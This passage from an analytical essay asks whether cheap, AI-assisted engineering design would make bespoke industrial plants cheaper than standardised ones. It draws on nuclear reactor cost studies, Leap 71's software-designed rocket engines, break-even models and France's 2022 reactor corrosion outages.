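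Hyundai Engineering's figure comes from work closer to design. The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Engi's 'World-Recognized AI Technology'... Utilized from Design to Construction* describes a program that automatically designs shelters and pipe racks, the steel frames that carry pipes across a plant. The company links it to a reduction of more than 30% in working hours. If these structures took up a tenth of a project's engineering hours, a 30% reduction would save about 3% of the total.

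None of these companies reports a measured saving on designing a whole plant. Roland Berger reports far smaller savings in engineering hours than the low fees in the ammonia test might suggest. One likely reason is that contractors must deliver designs that someone can approve and build, while the ammonia agents could stop at a preliminary draft.

### Rocket engines designed by software

Leap 71, a company in Dubai, has turned software-generated designs into hardware. Its program, Noyron, contains coded rules about physics, engineering and manufacturing. Noyron takes requirements such as thrust and propellant and generates the complete shape of a rocket engine, ready for a 3D printer. Leap 71's engineers did much of the design work when they wrote the rules, so each further engine needs little more from them.

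The first engine burned kerosene and liquid oxygen. It worked in a short firing in Britain in June 2024, and a long firing followed, according to *LEAP 71's AI-Designed Rocket Engine Passes First Hot-Fire Test*. *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024), from the test site's operator, AEL, confirms the long burn at 5 kilonewtons of thrust, enough to lift about half a tonne. A second engine with the same thrust was an aerospike, in which the exhaust expands around a central spike instead of inside a bell. It also fired successfully on the first attempt, according to Fraunhofer ILT, a German laser research institute.

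Leap 71 then built two methane-burning engines with four times the thrust, one with a bell nozzle and the other with an aerospike. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* reports that both went from specification to ignition in less than three weeks. That time included manufacturing and test preparation, so the design itself must have taken less.

The methane tests seem to have gone less well than the earlier ones. Leap 71 told Davies, a journalist at TCT Magazine, that its kerosene engines now work the first time and that it was "close to achieving the same" with methane. A successful firing is also weak evidence that an engine will survive repeated flights.

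The next engine, a 200-kilonewton aerospike, is ten times larger. Aspire Space (2026), which plans to use it on a spacecraft, announced in March 2026 that a manufacturer had finished it and that firing tests would follow later in the year. Zawya's *LEAP 71 scales computational rocket engine development to meganewton-class thrust* reports that Leap 71 intends its larger designs to include the turbomachinery that powers them. Turbopumps spin at very high speed, which creates problems that a printed combustion chamber does not have.

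Noyron automated the design, but people and machines still had to make and test-fire each engine. For example, a University of Sheffield team prepared the 5-kilonewton aerospike for its test. Making and testing can be quick for a small engine printed largely in one piece. But an ammonia plant contains many kinds of equipment from different suppliers, and nobody can test the whole plant until it is built.

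### What remains slow or human

Agents cannot work out the condition of the ground or an old pipe from a written brief, so someone has to drill, measure and inspect. Carlo Luzzatto, who runs the engineering and certification company Rina, told S&P Global that converting a gas pipeline to carry hydrogen or carbon dioxide means verifying its materials, welds, coatings and seals. Missing data also limited the AI-drafted nuclear chapter, which lacked basic properties of the reactor core because engineers had not yet settled them.

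Regulators also still rely on physical tests. In October 2026 the NRC finalized a rule that lets companies applying for a commercial license use analyses and test data from demonstration reactors authorized by other parts of the American government (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). The rule may spare companies from repeating a test, but someone still has to build and run the first reactor.

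Legal responsibility is harder to hand over to AI than drafting. Schweidtmann points out that engineering codes assume a person has taken responsibility for a design, which no one has done if one agent drafts it and another accepts it. The ammonia plant's hazard study is still a set of proposals because no team of people has met to go through it. Responsibility is also a problem in project management. Alvarez & Marsal's *The New Nuclear Delivery Model* (2026) argues that AI can give earlier warning of trouble on a nuclear project, but that using it does not settle who is accountable or who can compel others to act. An engineer still needs time to understand a design before signing it, however quickly the agents produced it.

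Suppliers also add delays. The ammonia agents shared one set of files, whereas a real project involves many companies with separate contracts and software. If a revised design needs a different compressor, the supplier has to confirm its weight, price and delivery date again, so frequent redesign could increase this work. The American Nuclear Society's *Westinghouse thinks AI scheduling will deliver nuclear projects on time and budget* reports that Westinghouse and Google hope to use AI to reschedule reactor construction around late deliveries and labor shortages. Better schedules could keep crews busy while they wait for a late component, but the supplier still needs time to make it.

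## Why might cheap design favor bespoke plants?

As design gets cheaper, sharing one design saves a company less money, while the poor fit between a standard plant and its site costs as much as before. Below some design cost, designing each plant separately becomes cheaper overall. That threshold also depends on the cost of validation and on how much the company saves through repetition, so cheap design alone may not be enough to favor bespoke plants.

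### The break-even point

Suppose a company plans to build N plants that make the same product at different sites. Four amounts decide whether it should use one design or N designs:

- F, the design cost
- V, the cost of validating each design
- m, the average loss per plant when a standard design fits its site badly
- r, the average saving per plant from repetition, apart from design and validation (for example, crews who work faster on the tenth plant than on the first)

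With a standard design, the N plants share F + V, and each plant also loses m and gains r. With bespoke designs, each plant bears the full F + V, but there is no m and no r. On top of the basic cost of construction, each plant therefore costs

standard: (F + V) ÷ N + m − r

bespoke: F + V

Bespoke plants are cheaper when

m − r > (F + V)(1 − 1/N)

The left side is the net harm standardization does to each plant, and the right side is what each plant saves by sharing a design. The table shows an invented example with ten plants, with amounts in millions of dollars.

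| Case | F | V | m | r | m − r | (F + V)(1 − 1/N) | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive design | 100 | 40 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 126 | Standard |
| Design ten times cheaper | 10 | 40 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 45 | Bespoke |
| Cheap design, but repetition saves 50 | 10 | 40 | 80 | 50 | 30 | 45 | Standard |
| Cheap design and cheap validation, repetition saves 50 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 50 | 30 | 18 | Bespoke |

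If 10 plants share a standard design, repetition saves $50 million per plant, and validation costs $40 million, the standard design is cheaper even when design work is free, because sharing the validation alone saves $36 million per plant. Validation would have to cost less than about $23 million before bespoke plants became cheaper. AI can draft approval documents, but it doesn't shorten pressure tests.

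Beyond the first few plants, the number built matters little. When design is expensive and r is zero, bespoke plants are the better choice if the company builds only two, and the standard design is better for three or more. The threshold then rises slowly, from $126 million with ten plants to $140 million with a thousand. When design is ten times cheaper, the threshold never exceeds $50 million, so bespoke plants are the better choice however many the company builds. This somewhat overstates the case, because r usually grows with the number of copies.

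The model also favors bespoke plants by assuming that each new design fits perfectly. If a bespoke design recovered only half of the $80 million loss, it would gain $40 million, less than the $45 million threshold, and the standard design would again be the better choice. Current AI may well fall short in this way. The agents in *Context is all you need* propose a process but do little to optimize it beyond basic reasoning about its performance. The paper suggests giving them access to the simulator's own optimization tools, which would probably have been enough to improve the design in one of its tests. Those tools would help with temperatures and flows, but finding a better arrangement of equipment is harder.

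### What poor fit costs

A small loss each year can add up to a large m. If a plant earns $8 million less than it could each year for 20 years, the present value of the loss is about $79 million at an 8% discount rate, almost exactly the m in the example. The annual loss is less than 1% of the price of a $1 billion plant.

Many losses of this kind come from differences in the raw material. A refinery for light, low-sulfur crude oil can't process cheaper, heavier crude without extra equipment. If the standard refinery includes that equipment, owners who only ever buy light crude pay for units they don't need. Similarly, hard ore takes more grinding than soft ore, so a standard mill may limit the whole plant's output at a mine with hard ore and run below capacity at a mine with soft ore.

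A standard design may also suit a site's climate or space poorly. Air at 40 °C is about 8% less dense than air at 15 °C, so a gas turbine that draws in the same volume takes in less air by mass and produces less power. A standard layout that suits an open field may not fit between the existing units of a chemical works, and the owner may have to clear land or run long pipes to a site farther away.

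Manufacturers can avoid some of these losses by building every unit for the hardest conditions. *Modular Mechanism Design Optimization in Large-Scale Systems with Manufacturing Cost Considerations* (2025) notes that a single high-specification module performs consistently, but many users pay for more than they need. Poor fit then raises the purchase price instead of reducing the plant's output.

Operators can also adjust standard equipment after installation, though this may recover only part of the loss. *Tuning turbine rotor design for very large wind farms* (2018) calculates the best rotor for different ratios of blade-tip speed to wind speed. Changing the blade angle can help a rotor running at a ratio it wasn't designed for, but a rotor designed for that ratio does better.

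Data from existing plants probably understate m. Companies tend to build a standard plant where it fits and to reject sites where it would do badly. If a bespoke plant would have been profitable at a rejected site, the lost profit doesn't appear in anyone's accounts.

### Why unit size matters

A hundredfold cut would bring the cost of a $100 million design down to $1 million. That would add only 0.1% to the price of a $1 billion plant, but it would double the price of a $1 million machine, and no buyer would pay that much more for a slightly better fit.

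The next table shows how far the cost of a $100 million design would have to fall before designing one unit separately became worthwhile. It assumes the better fit is worth 5% of the unit's price. It leaves out validation and savings from repetition, and treats the standard design's cost per copy as negligible.

| Price of one unit | Value of a better fit | Design must become cheaper by a factor of |
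|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $50 million | 2 |
| $50 million | $2.5 million | 40 |
| $1 million | $50,000 | 2,000 |
| $200 | $10 | 10 million |

Small products often take less design work than large ones, so the real contrast is less extreme. But mass producers sell so many units that they can afford to spend thousands of times the price of one unit on its design. Cheap design should therefore change large and mid-sized equipment long before it changes mass-produced units.

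The steel tower of an offshore wind turbine is an example of mid-sized equipment. *Offshore Wind Turbine Tower Design and Optimization* (2025) estimates that the tower of a 12-megawatt turbine costs about $2.9 million, and that of a 22-megawatt turbine about $5.2 million, if the price per kilowatt stays the same. If designing a tower for its exact position in the wind farm made it 10% cheaper, the saving would be about $290,000 for the smaller turbine and $520,000 for the larger one. That saving would have to cover each tower's design and certification.

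Software may bring the design work well below that level. The same review cites a generative design framework that cut the time required by 99.93% by using a fast approximation of the full calculations. The review also reports that better design has saved 10–25% of the steel in monopiles, the large tubes that hold turbines to the seabed. Much of that saving may come from general design improvements that a standard monopile could also use.

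For small units, the size of the order can matter more than the price of each unit. At $200 each, the 1.9 million modules of a one-gigawatt solar farm would cost $380 million, and a 5% better fit would be worth $19 million. A custom module for that one farm would pay off if the cost of designing it fell from $100 million to about a fifth of that. Solar modules will probably stay standard anyway, because they work about equally well at most sites and a factory would have to change its production line for each order. So for a large buyer of small units, a low m and a high r may do more than the cost of design to keep the units standard.

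### Choosing the number of designs

A company can use one design for all its plants, create a separate design for each, or develop a few designs and give each site the one that fits best.

In this example, ten sites differ only in one condition, such as summer temperature, and are spaced in equal steps. Each plant loses $32 million for every step between its site's temperature and the temperature it was designed for. A single design for the middle of the range therefore loses an average of $80 million per plant, as in the earlier example. The table shows the total cost of poor fit, design and validation for all ten plants, in millions of dollars, assuming no savings from repetition.

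| Number of designs | Cost of poor fit | Total if each design costs 140 | Total if each design costs 50 | Total if each design costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 940 | 850 | 820 |
| 2 | 384 | **664** | 484 | 424 |
| 3 | 256 | 676 | 406 | 316 |
| 4 | 192 | 752 | **392** | 272 |
| 5 | 160 | 860 | 410 | 260 |
| 10 | 0 | 1,400 | 500 | **200** |

At the original cost of $140 million to create and validate each design, the company should use two designs. If design work alone becomes ten times cheaper, the cost per design falls to $50 million and the best number rises to four. Ten bespoke designs would then cost less overall than a single standard design, but $108 million more than four designs. Designing every plant separately is the best choice only if validation becomes cheap too.

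With many sites, there is a simple rule for the best number of designs. Let D be the cost of one design with its validation, and M the total cost of poor fit when all the sites share one design. If k designs cut the cost of poor fit to about M ÷ k, the total is kD + M ÷ k, which is lowest when

k = √(M ÷ D)

If the cost of a design falls to a hundredth, the number of designs therefore rises only tenfold. Each additional design helps less than the one before, because it replaces a design that was already fairly close to what was needed.

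Economic models of consumer goods predict a stronger effect. Dixit and Stiglitz, in *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity* (1977), studied which products an economy should make when each product has economies of scale. Krugman (1980), in *Scale Economies, Product Differentiation, and the Pattern of Trade*, used a similar model to explain why similar countries trade with each other. To make x units of a good, a firm needs α + βx workers, where α is a fixed cost and β is the labor in each unit. New firms enter the market until nobody makes a profit. With L workers in the economy, the number of different goods is

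n = L(1 − θ) ÷ α

Here θ is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower when buyers care more about variety. If there are a million workers, θ is 0.8 and α is 1,000 workers, the economy makes 200 different goods. If α falls to 100, it makes 2,000, each in a tenth of the quantity. In both cases 200,000 of the million workers work on fixed costs, because firms use the whole saving to create more products.

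The effect on plants would probably be smaller than the model predicts. All goods in the model are equally different from each other, however many there are, so adding one never makes the others closer substitutes. Krugman acknowledges that products probably do become closer substitutes as their number grows, but he chose the simpler assumption because it is easier to work with. The fixed cost α also includes costs other than design, such as tooling and validation. If design were half of α, a tenfold cut in design cost would lower α by 45% and raise the number of goods by about 80%.

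### Shorter production runs

Cheap design can also change how factories work, which could lower r, the saving a company gives up when it stops repeating a design. *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) explains how several such changes can reinforce one another. When computer-aided design (CAD) gets cheaper, a company can afford to offer more products and update them more often. It then switches between products more often, which makes it worth buying flexible machines that are quick to set up. Short production runs cost less on those machines, so the company gains even more from new designs.

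Economists call such choices complements because doing more of one raises the payoff from doing more of another. Milgrom and Roberts's method doesn't require the choices to vary smoothly, so it suits decisions such as whether to buy a machine at all. It also allows a small fall in the price of design to make a firm switch from long runs of a standard product to short runs of many products.

Åstebro, Colombo and Seri (2005), in *The Diffusion of Complementary ICTs*, tested one link in this chain with a 1993 survey of when American metalworking plants had adopted CAD and computer-controlled machine tools. Of 330 plants, 36% had both, compared with the roughly 26% expected if the two decisions had been unrelated. Plants that already had one technology were more likely to adopt the other, even after the researchers allowed for differences between plants. A fall in the price of CAD also made plants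 more likely to buy the machine tools.

The price result is weaker than the rest because the researchers had no direct data on CAD prices and used computer prices instead. These machine tools also contain computers, so cheaper computing may have encouraged plants to buy them for reasons unrelated to design. The survey doesn't show whether production runs got shorter. Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw (2005), in *How Does Information Technology Really Affect Productivity?*, did find that valve makers that bought new computerized equipment moved to smaller, customized batches, though faster machine set-up probably contributed more than cheaper design.

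The economist George Norman compares flexible factories with factories dedicated to particular products, and finds that firms should prefer flexible ones only under two conditions. Making several products with the same equipment must save a lot of money, and the factory must be able to customize at little extra cost, with results almost as good as a custom-built product. Cheap design helps with the second condition, but only if the factory's machines can make the designs.

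### A standard core with adapted parts

Companies can keep much of r and still avoid much of m by repeating the expensive, hard-to-validate core of a plant and adapting the parts around it. One example is a carbon capture project for a large ethanol producer.

*Cloning design provides plug-and-play approach for carbon capture* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2023) describes a method in which engineers use the same compressors, drying units and pipe sections at every site and customize only the equipment that connects the carbon capture unit to the surrounding plant. The article's author works for the company that developed the method, so the article is better evidence of how the method works than of how much it saves.

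An invented example shows how cheap design affects this option. It uses the ten plants from before, with m at 80, r at 50 and V at 40. Suppose that adapting the standard plant to a site removes three quarters of the loss from poor fit and keeps four fifths of the savings from repetition. Each adaptation requires $5 million in validation plus $30 million in design work, which falls to $3 million once design is ten times cheaper. The table gives the cost per plant on top of basic construction, in millions of dollars.

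| Option | Expensive design | Design ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44 | 35 |
| Bespoke | 140 | 50 |
| Standard core, adapted parts | 29 | −7 |

The negative figure means that repetition saves more than the combined cost of design, validation and poor fit. Cheap design raises the adapted plant's lead over the standard one from $15 million to $42 million. Most of that lead depends on light validation. If regulators treated each adapted plant as a new design, so that validation cost the full $40 million every time, the lead would shrink to $7 million.

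To automate the adaptation, engineers would first decide which features may change, such as the size of the coolers, the route of the pipes and the depth of the foundations, and set limits for each. Software would then use a site's data to adapt those features, simulate the whole plant and produce the drawings. If engineers had already validated the full range of sizes, they would only need to check that each plant stayed within it. The software would have to carry every change through the rest of the design, which the agent that enlarged Schweidtmann's ammonia plant did not do for the pipes.

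Another approach is to assemble different plants from ready-made modules. *An Ontology-Based Capability Description of MTP Modules* (2023) describes the Module Type Package, a standard that German industry associations are developing. Each module offers standardized services, so engineers can combine modules and rearrange them later. Choosing the best module for each step is still complex, and software can do part of this work only if manufacturers describe their modules in machine-readable form. *Design standardization of unit operations for reducing the capital intensity and cost* extends the idea to plants that make different products, designing several small chemical processes together so that they can share equipment.

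*Optimal Design Approaches for Cost-Effective Manufacturing and Deployment of Chemical Process Families* (Stinchfield, Jan and colleagues, 2024) calculates how many standard sizes a set of carbon capture plants should share. In these plants, a liquid absorbs carbon dioxide from exhaust gas in one column, the absorber, and releases it in another, the regenerator. The researchers considered 63 plants, one for each combination of seven gas flows and nine carbon dioxide concentrations. They allowed six absorber diameters and eight regenerator diameters, and ran 15,120 simulations to find the cost of each combination.

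The cheapest solution used four absorber sizes and four regenerator sizes. These eight designs can form 16 absorber-regenerator pairs, so the plants could vary more than the columns did. The whole set cost $72.5 million a year, about 3% less than the $74.86 million it cost when the researchers chose the best columns for each plant separately and gave no discount for repetition.

In this case, repetition saved about $2.38 million a year, and the poorer fit from giving up individually chosen columns offset almost none of that. But the individually designed plants also had to use the listed diameters, so a truly bespoke column might have done better. With 63 plants and so few diameters, many of those plants must also have shared sizes, and a manufacturer could have given them a discount too. Operating costs were far larger than equipment costs, so a standard design that raised operating costs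 by 4% would have wiped out the saving.

The calculation has no separate charge for each additional design, so free engineering would not change the result. The result depends on how much less a column costs when a manufacturer makes it repeatedly. Stinchfield and colleagues assumed that this discount approaches 30% as the number of copies grows.

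## What does repeating a design save besides design work?

Companies that repeat a design can also save on construction, tooling, approval, spare parts and training. In the break-even model, all of these savings except approval make up r, and cheap design labor leaves most of them in place. Cost data from reactors, which are some of the best available, suggest that the savings are real but depend on the same firm building the same model again.

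### Where the savings come from

Crews and suppliers get faster with practice. A crew that has installed a cooling system knows which pipe has to go in first and which valve is hard to reach afterward. A supplier that has made one pressure vessel can reuse its cutting plans and avoid the mistakes it made the first time.

Tooling includes molds, test rigs and the frames that hold parts in place for welding. Like a design, a set of tools is a one-time cost that a company can spread over many copies. If the tools for a plant's large components cost $30 million, building ten identical plants brings the tooling cost down to $3 million per plant. If all ten are bespoke, it could be as high as $30 million per plant. AI can design a mold cheaply, but a factory still has to make it.

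A regulator can approve a standard design once, but inspectors still have to check every copy. The NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned Report* lists about 34,400 hours of direct inspection for unit 3 at the Vogtle nuclear plant and about 19,100 for unit 4, or 44% fewer. The two units share a design and a site, so this is close to the best case for repetition. The project also generated 195 requests to amend its licenses.

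Identical plants can share spare parts. Suppose ten plants each depend on one large pump, a replacement takes a year to arrive, and each pump has about a one-in-ten chance of failing in that time. The owner needs ten spares if every pump is different, but if the pumps are identical, four spares have more than a 99% chance of being enough for all ten plants. This assumes that the pumps fail independently, which would not hold if the shared design had a defect.

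Operators can move between identical plants with little retraining, and the owner needs only one training simulator. This saving is probably small for a mostly automated plant and larger for a reactor, which needs highly trained staff in the control room at all times.

### The MIT study of American reactors

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), a study by researchers at MIT, found that later American reactors of a given design cost more than the first. The study began with the construction costs of 107 plants, adjusted for inflation and excluding interest. Each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, the cost of a plant more than doubled (a learning rate of −115%).

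Because an average over many designs could hide savings within each one, the researchers looked separately at the four standard reactor designs with more than 8 gigawatts installed in the United States. An international guideline for estimating reactor costs predicts that, beyond this point, costs fall by 6% with every doubling of capacity. But costs rose for all four designs. The first plant was the cheapest for three of the designs and among the cheapest for the fourth.

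To find out why, they used a Department of Energy database that divides the cost of a plant with one common Westinghouse reactor into 61 accounts. They compared 1976 with 1987 and calculated how much each account contributed to the increase:

share of account i = (rise in the cost of account i) ÷ (rise in the cost of the whole plant)

Indirect costs caused 72% of the increase. These costs cover work that supports construction, such as engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and start-up tests. Direct costs cover equipment, materials and the labor that installs them.

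Some of that 72% was design work. One of the largest items was home-office engineering, which covers design as well as purchasing, scheduling and cost control. Engineers had more to do even though the reactor model stayed the same. The database's 1988 commentary attributes the extra work to new safety rules, designs that kept changing in response, parts that clashed on site, and too little time between engineering and construction. Cheap design labor would have reduced the cost of redrawing the plant, but not the cost of rework on site.

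The researchers then studied labor productivity in one structure, the airtight steel and concrete containment building around the reactor. For each material, they calculated cost roughly as

cost per cubic meter = price of the material + hourly wage ÷ cubic meters installed per hour

Between 1976 and 1987 the design of the building did not change, but workers installed about 50% less concrete and about 40% less steel per hour. At constant wages, that doubles the labor cost of a cubic meter of concrete and raises that of steel by two thirds. Productivity in American construction as a whole fell by about 14% over the period of the study, and nuclear productivity fell five to six times faster. The sharpest drop came just after the Three Mile Island accident.

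The problem continued at Vogtle and at V.C. Summer, an abandoned project in South Carolina, where crews installed steel three to four times more slowly than expected under industry guidelines, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly. Both projects used prefabricated wall modules that should have saved labor on site. Eash-Gates and colleagues mention extra quality checks and gaps in training as possible reasons why the modules did not raise productivity.

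Most of the increase in the containment building's cost came after 1987 and had a different cause. Westinghouse introduced a new design in which the steel shell stands apart from the concrete so that air can cool it in an accident, and this shell had to be five times as thick. The years before 1987 are a better test of repetition because builders were still using the old design.

### Was it really the same plant?

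These results refute the assumption, common in cost forecasts, that reactors get cheaper simply because builders repeat a design. They are much weaker evidence that repetition saves nothing, because many of the plants were not true copies. "Standard" referred to the reactor model, and the rest of the plant could differ. Eash-Gates and colleagues acknowledge that these differences may have contributed to the rising costs. MIT News' *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* (2020) reports that many of the excess costs came from delays when builders made last-minute design changes to suit local conditions.

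Plants that start out alike can also become different over time. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear plant design needs blue sky approach*, an aircraft type's original designer always takes part in the response to a safety problem. Reactor vendors have no such continuing responsibility, so different owners may fix the same problem in different ways.

Later plants also faced newer rules and less productive crews, whatever their design. Suppose repetition saves 8% with every doubling of the number of plants built, but new rules and other changes raise all construction costs by 10% a year. If the fourth plant comes six years after the first, repetition makes it 15% cheaper than it would otherwise have been. It still costs 50% more than the first plant, so a chart of costs would show only the increase.

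### French and American reactors

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2015), in *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, tried to separate the effect of experience from these other changes. They compared the United States, where many firms managed reactor projects, with France, where the utility EDF acted as architect-engineer for every plant. American costs rose from €600 per kilowatt for a plant completed in 1972 to €8,500 for one completed in 1989. French costs rose less, from about €920 per kilowatt in 1980 to €2,200 in 2000.

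The detailed figures come from the working-paper version, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2013). It uses 128 observations, counting each pair of French reactors as one because France published costs by pair. The model estimates cost and construction time together, since slow projects cost more. It also controls for reactor size, wages, cement prices, the general trend over time, lasting differences between the two countries, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

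The analysis separates a firm's own experience from that of other firms, and experience with the same reactor model from experience with other models. Costs fell only when the same firm had already built the same reactor model. A firm's experience with other models did not make its next plant cheaper, and neither did other firms' experience with the same model.

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel conclude that the second reactor of a model costs 12.4% less if the same firm builds it. But the saving may be smaller, because they also describe the estimate as an elasticity, meaning that 1% more experience lowers cost by about 0.124%. Doubling a firm's experience would then save about 8%. Their costs also include engineering, so part of the saving is probably design work that the firm did not have to repeat. The saving on construction alone could be considerably smaller.

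Their results for construction time are better evidence that repeating a design saves more than design work. They measure how standardized a country's projects are by squaring each model's share of the reactors under construction and adding the squares. The sum is 1 if all the reactors are the same model and 0.25 if there are four equally common models. France averaged 0.47 and the United States 0.15.

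They estimated the effect of this index on construction time with data from six countries, including Japan and South Korea. Their estimates imply that American reactors would have taken about 9–14% less time to build if the United States had been as standardized as France. French reactors took an average of 6.5 years to build and American ones 9.3, so standardization would explain about 0.8 to 1.3 years of the 2.8-year difference, or roughly 30–46% of it. In their main cost model, a plant that takes 1% longer to build costs about 1.9% more.

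Evidence on costs elsewhere is thinner. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) notes that three earlier studies of American and French costs cover only 26% of the reactors built worldwide between 1960 and 2010. Idaho National Laboratory reports that China built its second series of AP1000 reactors, the Westinghouse design used at Vogtle, on a much shorter schedule than the first. The shorter schedule is consistent with learning, although the first series also had the problems of a new design.

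The evidence does not support the claim that firms standardize mainly to save design costs. If costs fall 8% with each doubling of the number of plants a firm has built, its tenth plant would cost about a quarter less than its first. That saving is more than the entire engineering budget of most plants, although some of it is in engineering.

### Choosing which design to repeat

Builders who repeat one design get better at building it. But a company that standardizes too early, before trying several designs to find out which is best, may repeat a poor one many times. The economists Paul David and Geoffrey Rothwell studied this trade-off in 1996, and they still blamed a lack of standardization for the rapidly rising cost of American reactors.

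Rothwell (2001), in *Standardization, Diversity, and Learning in China's Nuclear Power Program*, applied the idea to China, which was then buying reactors from Chinese, French, Canadian and Russian vendors for four sites. Financing constraints partly explained this variety. Rothwell argued that it could still be a good strategy if China treated the plants as experiments, learned from the differences, and later settled on one design, which might mean running the plants for a while before choosing.

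Cheap design makes it more affordable to try several designs before repeating one. Suppose any new design is equally likely to produce plants that cost $900 million, $1 billion or $1.1 billion, and nobody knows the cost until the first plant is running. A company that picks a design at random pays $1 billion per plant on average. If it instead builds one plant to each of four designs and then repeats the cheapest, its later plants cost $921 million each on average, or $79 million less.

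The experiment requires three extra designs, which cost $420 million at the earlier examples' $140 million each for design and validation. The company needs six later plants to recover that money. If design work becomes ten times cheaper and validation costs stay the same, the extra designs cost $150 million and the company needs only two later plants. But it still has to wait years for the first four plants to start running, and it gives up the savings from repetition on those four.

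In this example, cheap design leads to more variety at first and then to a better standard, rather than to a permanent fleet of bespoke plants.

### When one fault stops many plants

The main danger of repetition is that a fault in one plant may exist in all of them. In late 2021, during a routine ten-year inspection of the Civaux 1 reactor, the French utility EDF discovered cracks near welds in pipes that would inject cooling water in an emergency. According to EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022*, checks on the three other reactors of the same series found similar defects. EDF later identified the 16 newest of its 56 reactors as the most susceptible to the cracking.

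The cause was stress corrosion, in which mechanical stress and the chemical environment together crack a metal. The pipes were made of a stainless steel that engineers had considered resistant. ASN, the French nuclear regulator at the time, reported that the main factors were the shape of the pipes and the stresses from heat. EDF shut down all four reactors of the Civaux series and brought forward inspections at several others.

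French nuclear output fell by 81.7 terawatt-hours, or 23%, from 2021 to 2022, when it was 279 terawatt-hours. That was 30% below the average of the previous 20 years, according to *Bilan électrique 2022* (2023), the annual review by the grid operator RTE. France normally exports electricity, but in 2022 it imported 16.8 terawatt-hours more than it exported, according to EDF's *2022 Management Report* (2023).

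*Solde énergétique en 2022*, an analysis for the Banque de France (Gaulier and Serfaty, 2023), estimates that the corrosion worsened France's trade balance by €16 billion in 2022, and by €20 billion in total between 2021 and 2023, compared with a scenario in which the reactors kept running. Wholesale electricity would also have been about €40 per megawatt-hour cheaper in that scenario.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the corrosion. Gaulier and Serfaty attribute the whole fall in output since 2021 to it, but World Nuclear News' *EDF posts record loss in France due to reactor outages* reports that EDF was also catching up on repairs the pandemic had delayed. However, 2021 was already a weak year, so measuring from it makes the fall look smaller. Output recovered to about 320 terawatt-hours in 2023, according to The Local.

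The shared design explains only part of the damage. In *Stress Corrosion Cracking in French Reactors*, Simon (2024) reports that 972 weld inspections found 54 cracks more than 2 millimeters deep. Pipes with certain layouts had the most cracks. But all the corrosion cracks at least 6 millimeters deep were in welds that builders had repaired during construction. One was 23 millimeters deep, in a type of pipe with walls 20–25 millimeters thick. Temperatures in the pipes also varied between plants of the same design.

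Having several series of reactors partly protected France. If all 56 had used the most susceptible pipe layout, EDF might have had to inspect or shut down far more of them at once. This is a reason to use a few designs instead of one, but it doesn't require every plant to be different.

Using more designs makes losses less clustered without changing their average size. Suppose each design has a 5% chance of a fault that stops every plant built to it. A country would lose 5% of its capacity on average, whether it used one design or ten. With one design, it has a 5% chance of losing all its capacity. With ten equally common designs, it has a 40% chance of losing at least a tenth, but almost no chance of losing everything. Clustered losses do more harm because a country that loses a lot of power at once has to compete for expensive replacements.

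Repetition also makes a shared fault easier to fix. EDF decided to replace the vulnerable pipes at all 12 of the affected 1,300-megawatt reactors, including those where it had not confirmed cracks. It could then plan the work as a series of similar jobs. Owners of 12 bespoke plants would have had to diagnose each one and design a separate repair.

### Copying skill between different plants

The best counterargument for bespoke plants is that machines could share what they learn even when the plants differ. A human welder takes years to train, and a firm loses much of its experience when staff leave. If robots do the welding, their owner can copy an improved method to every other robot in hours. Two plants with very different layouts may still contain thousands of nearly identical welds, bolts and cable connections.

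Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that other firms' experience with the same reactor model did not lower costs, though much of it should have been relevant. This suggests that knowledge stayed within firms, a barrier that copying lessons between machines could remove. But a firm's own experience with other models did not lower costs either, so some lessons seem to apply only to one model, and copying them to a plant with a different design would not help much. The data cannot show how much each barrier matters, and both results come from human crews.

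Better welding also does little to help a crew that is waiting for work. According to interviews cited by Eash-Gates and colleagues, workers at American nuclear sites were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of poor management and workflow. Planning software could learn to avoid some of these problems at one site and apply the lessons at others.

Copying would replace some savings from repetition much better than others:

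| Saving from repetition | Could copied machine skill replace it? |
|---|---|
| Crews that learn | Largely, for tasks that recur in different plants |
| Suppliers that learn | Partly: machines can share methods, but a new part still needs a new set-up |
| Shared tooling | No: a part with a different shape may need its own mold or frame |
| One approval for many units | No: the regulator still has to review each design |
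| Shared spare parts | No: a spare pump has to fit |
| Operator training | Largely, if machines also run the plants |

Repairs at Flamanville 3, a French reactor then under construction, show that approvals are harder to copy than skill. EDF used remote-controlled robots to repair eight faulty welds where steam pipes pass through a wall. The regulator approved the process in March 2021, several weeks later than EDF had expected, and EDF finished the repairs that year. EDF adapted the process for four similar welds in the water supply pipes, but had to have the adapted version qualified separately. If moving robots from one set of pipes to another in the same plant requires new approval, moving them to a different plant probably will too. Regulators could reduce this burden by approving a method for a whole range of pipe sizes and materials.

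Even partial copying could favor bespoke plants. In the earlier example of ten plants with cheap design, repetition saved $50 million, and the standard design was the better choice unless that saving fell below $35 million. If $30 million of the saving comes from crews learning, and copying gives bespoke plants four fifths of that benefit, the advantage of repetition falls to $26 million and bespoke plants become cheaper. If crew learning accounts for only $10 million, copying reduces the advantage to $42 million and the standard design remains cheaper.

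Shared skill would also bring back some of the danger of a shared design. If every robot uses the same flawed welding method, the same kind of crack could appear in plants with no drawings in common. Similarly, one AI design model might make the same mistake in a hundred different plants. Owners could trace welding faults more easily if the robots recorded every weld. According to Simon, European regulators recommend that builders of new reactors keep such records and that operators retain them for the life of the plant.

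## Why might cheap design favor many small units?

Cheap design is most useful to companies that can quickly build and test what they design. Makers of small units can usually do this much faster than builders of large plants. Their advantage shrinks when tests or approvals are slow, and accurate simulation could give builders of large plants some of the same benefit.

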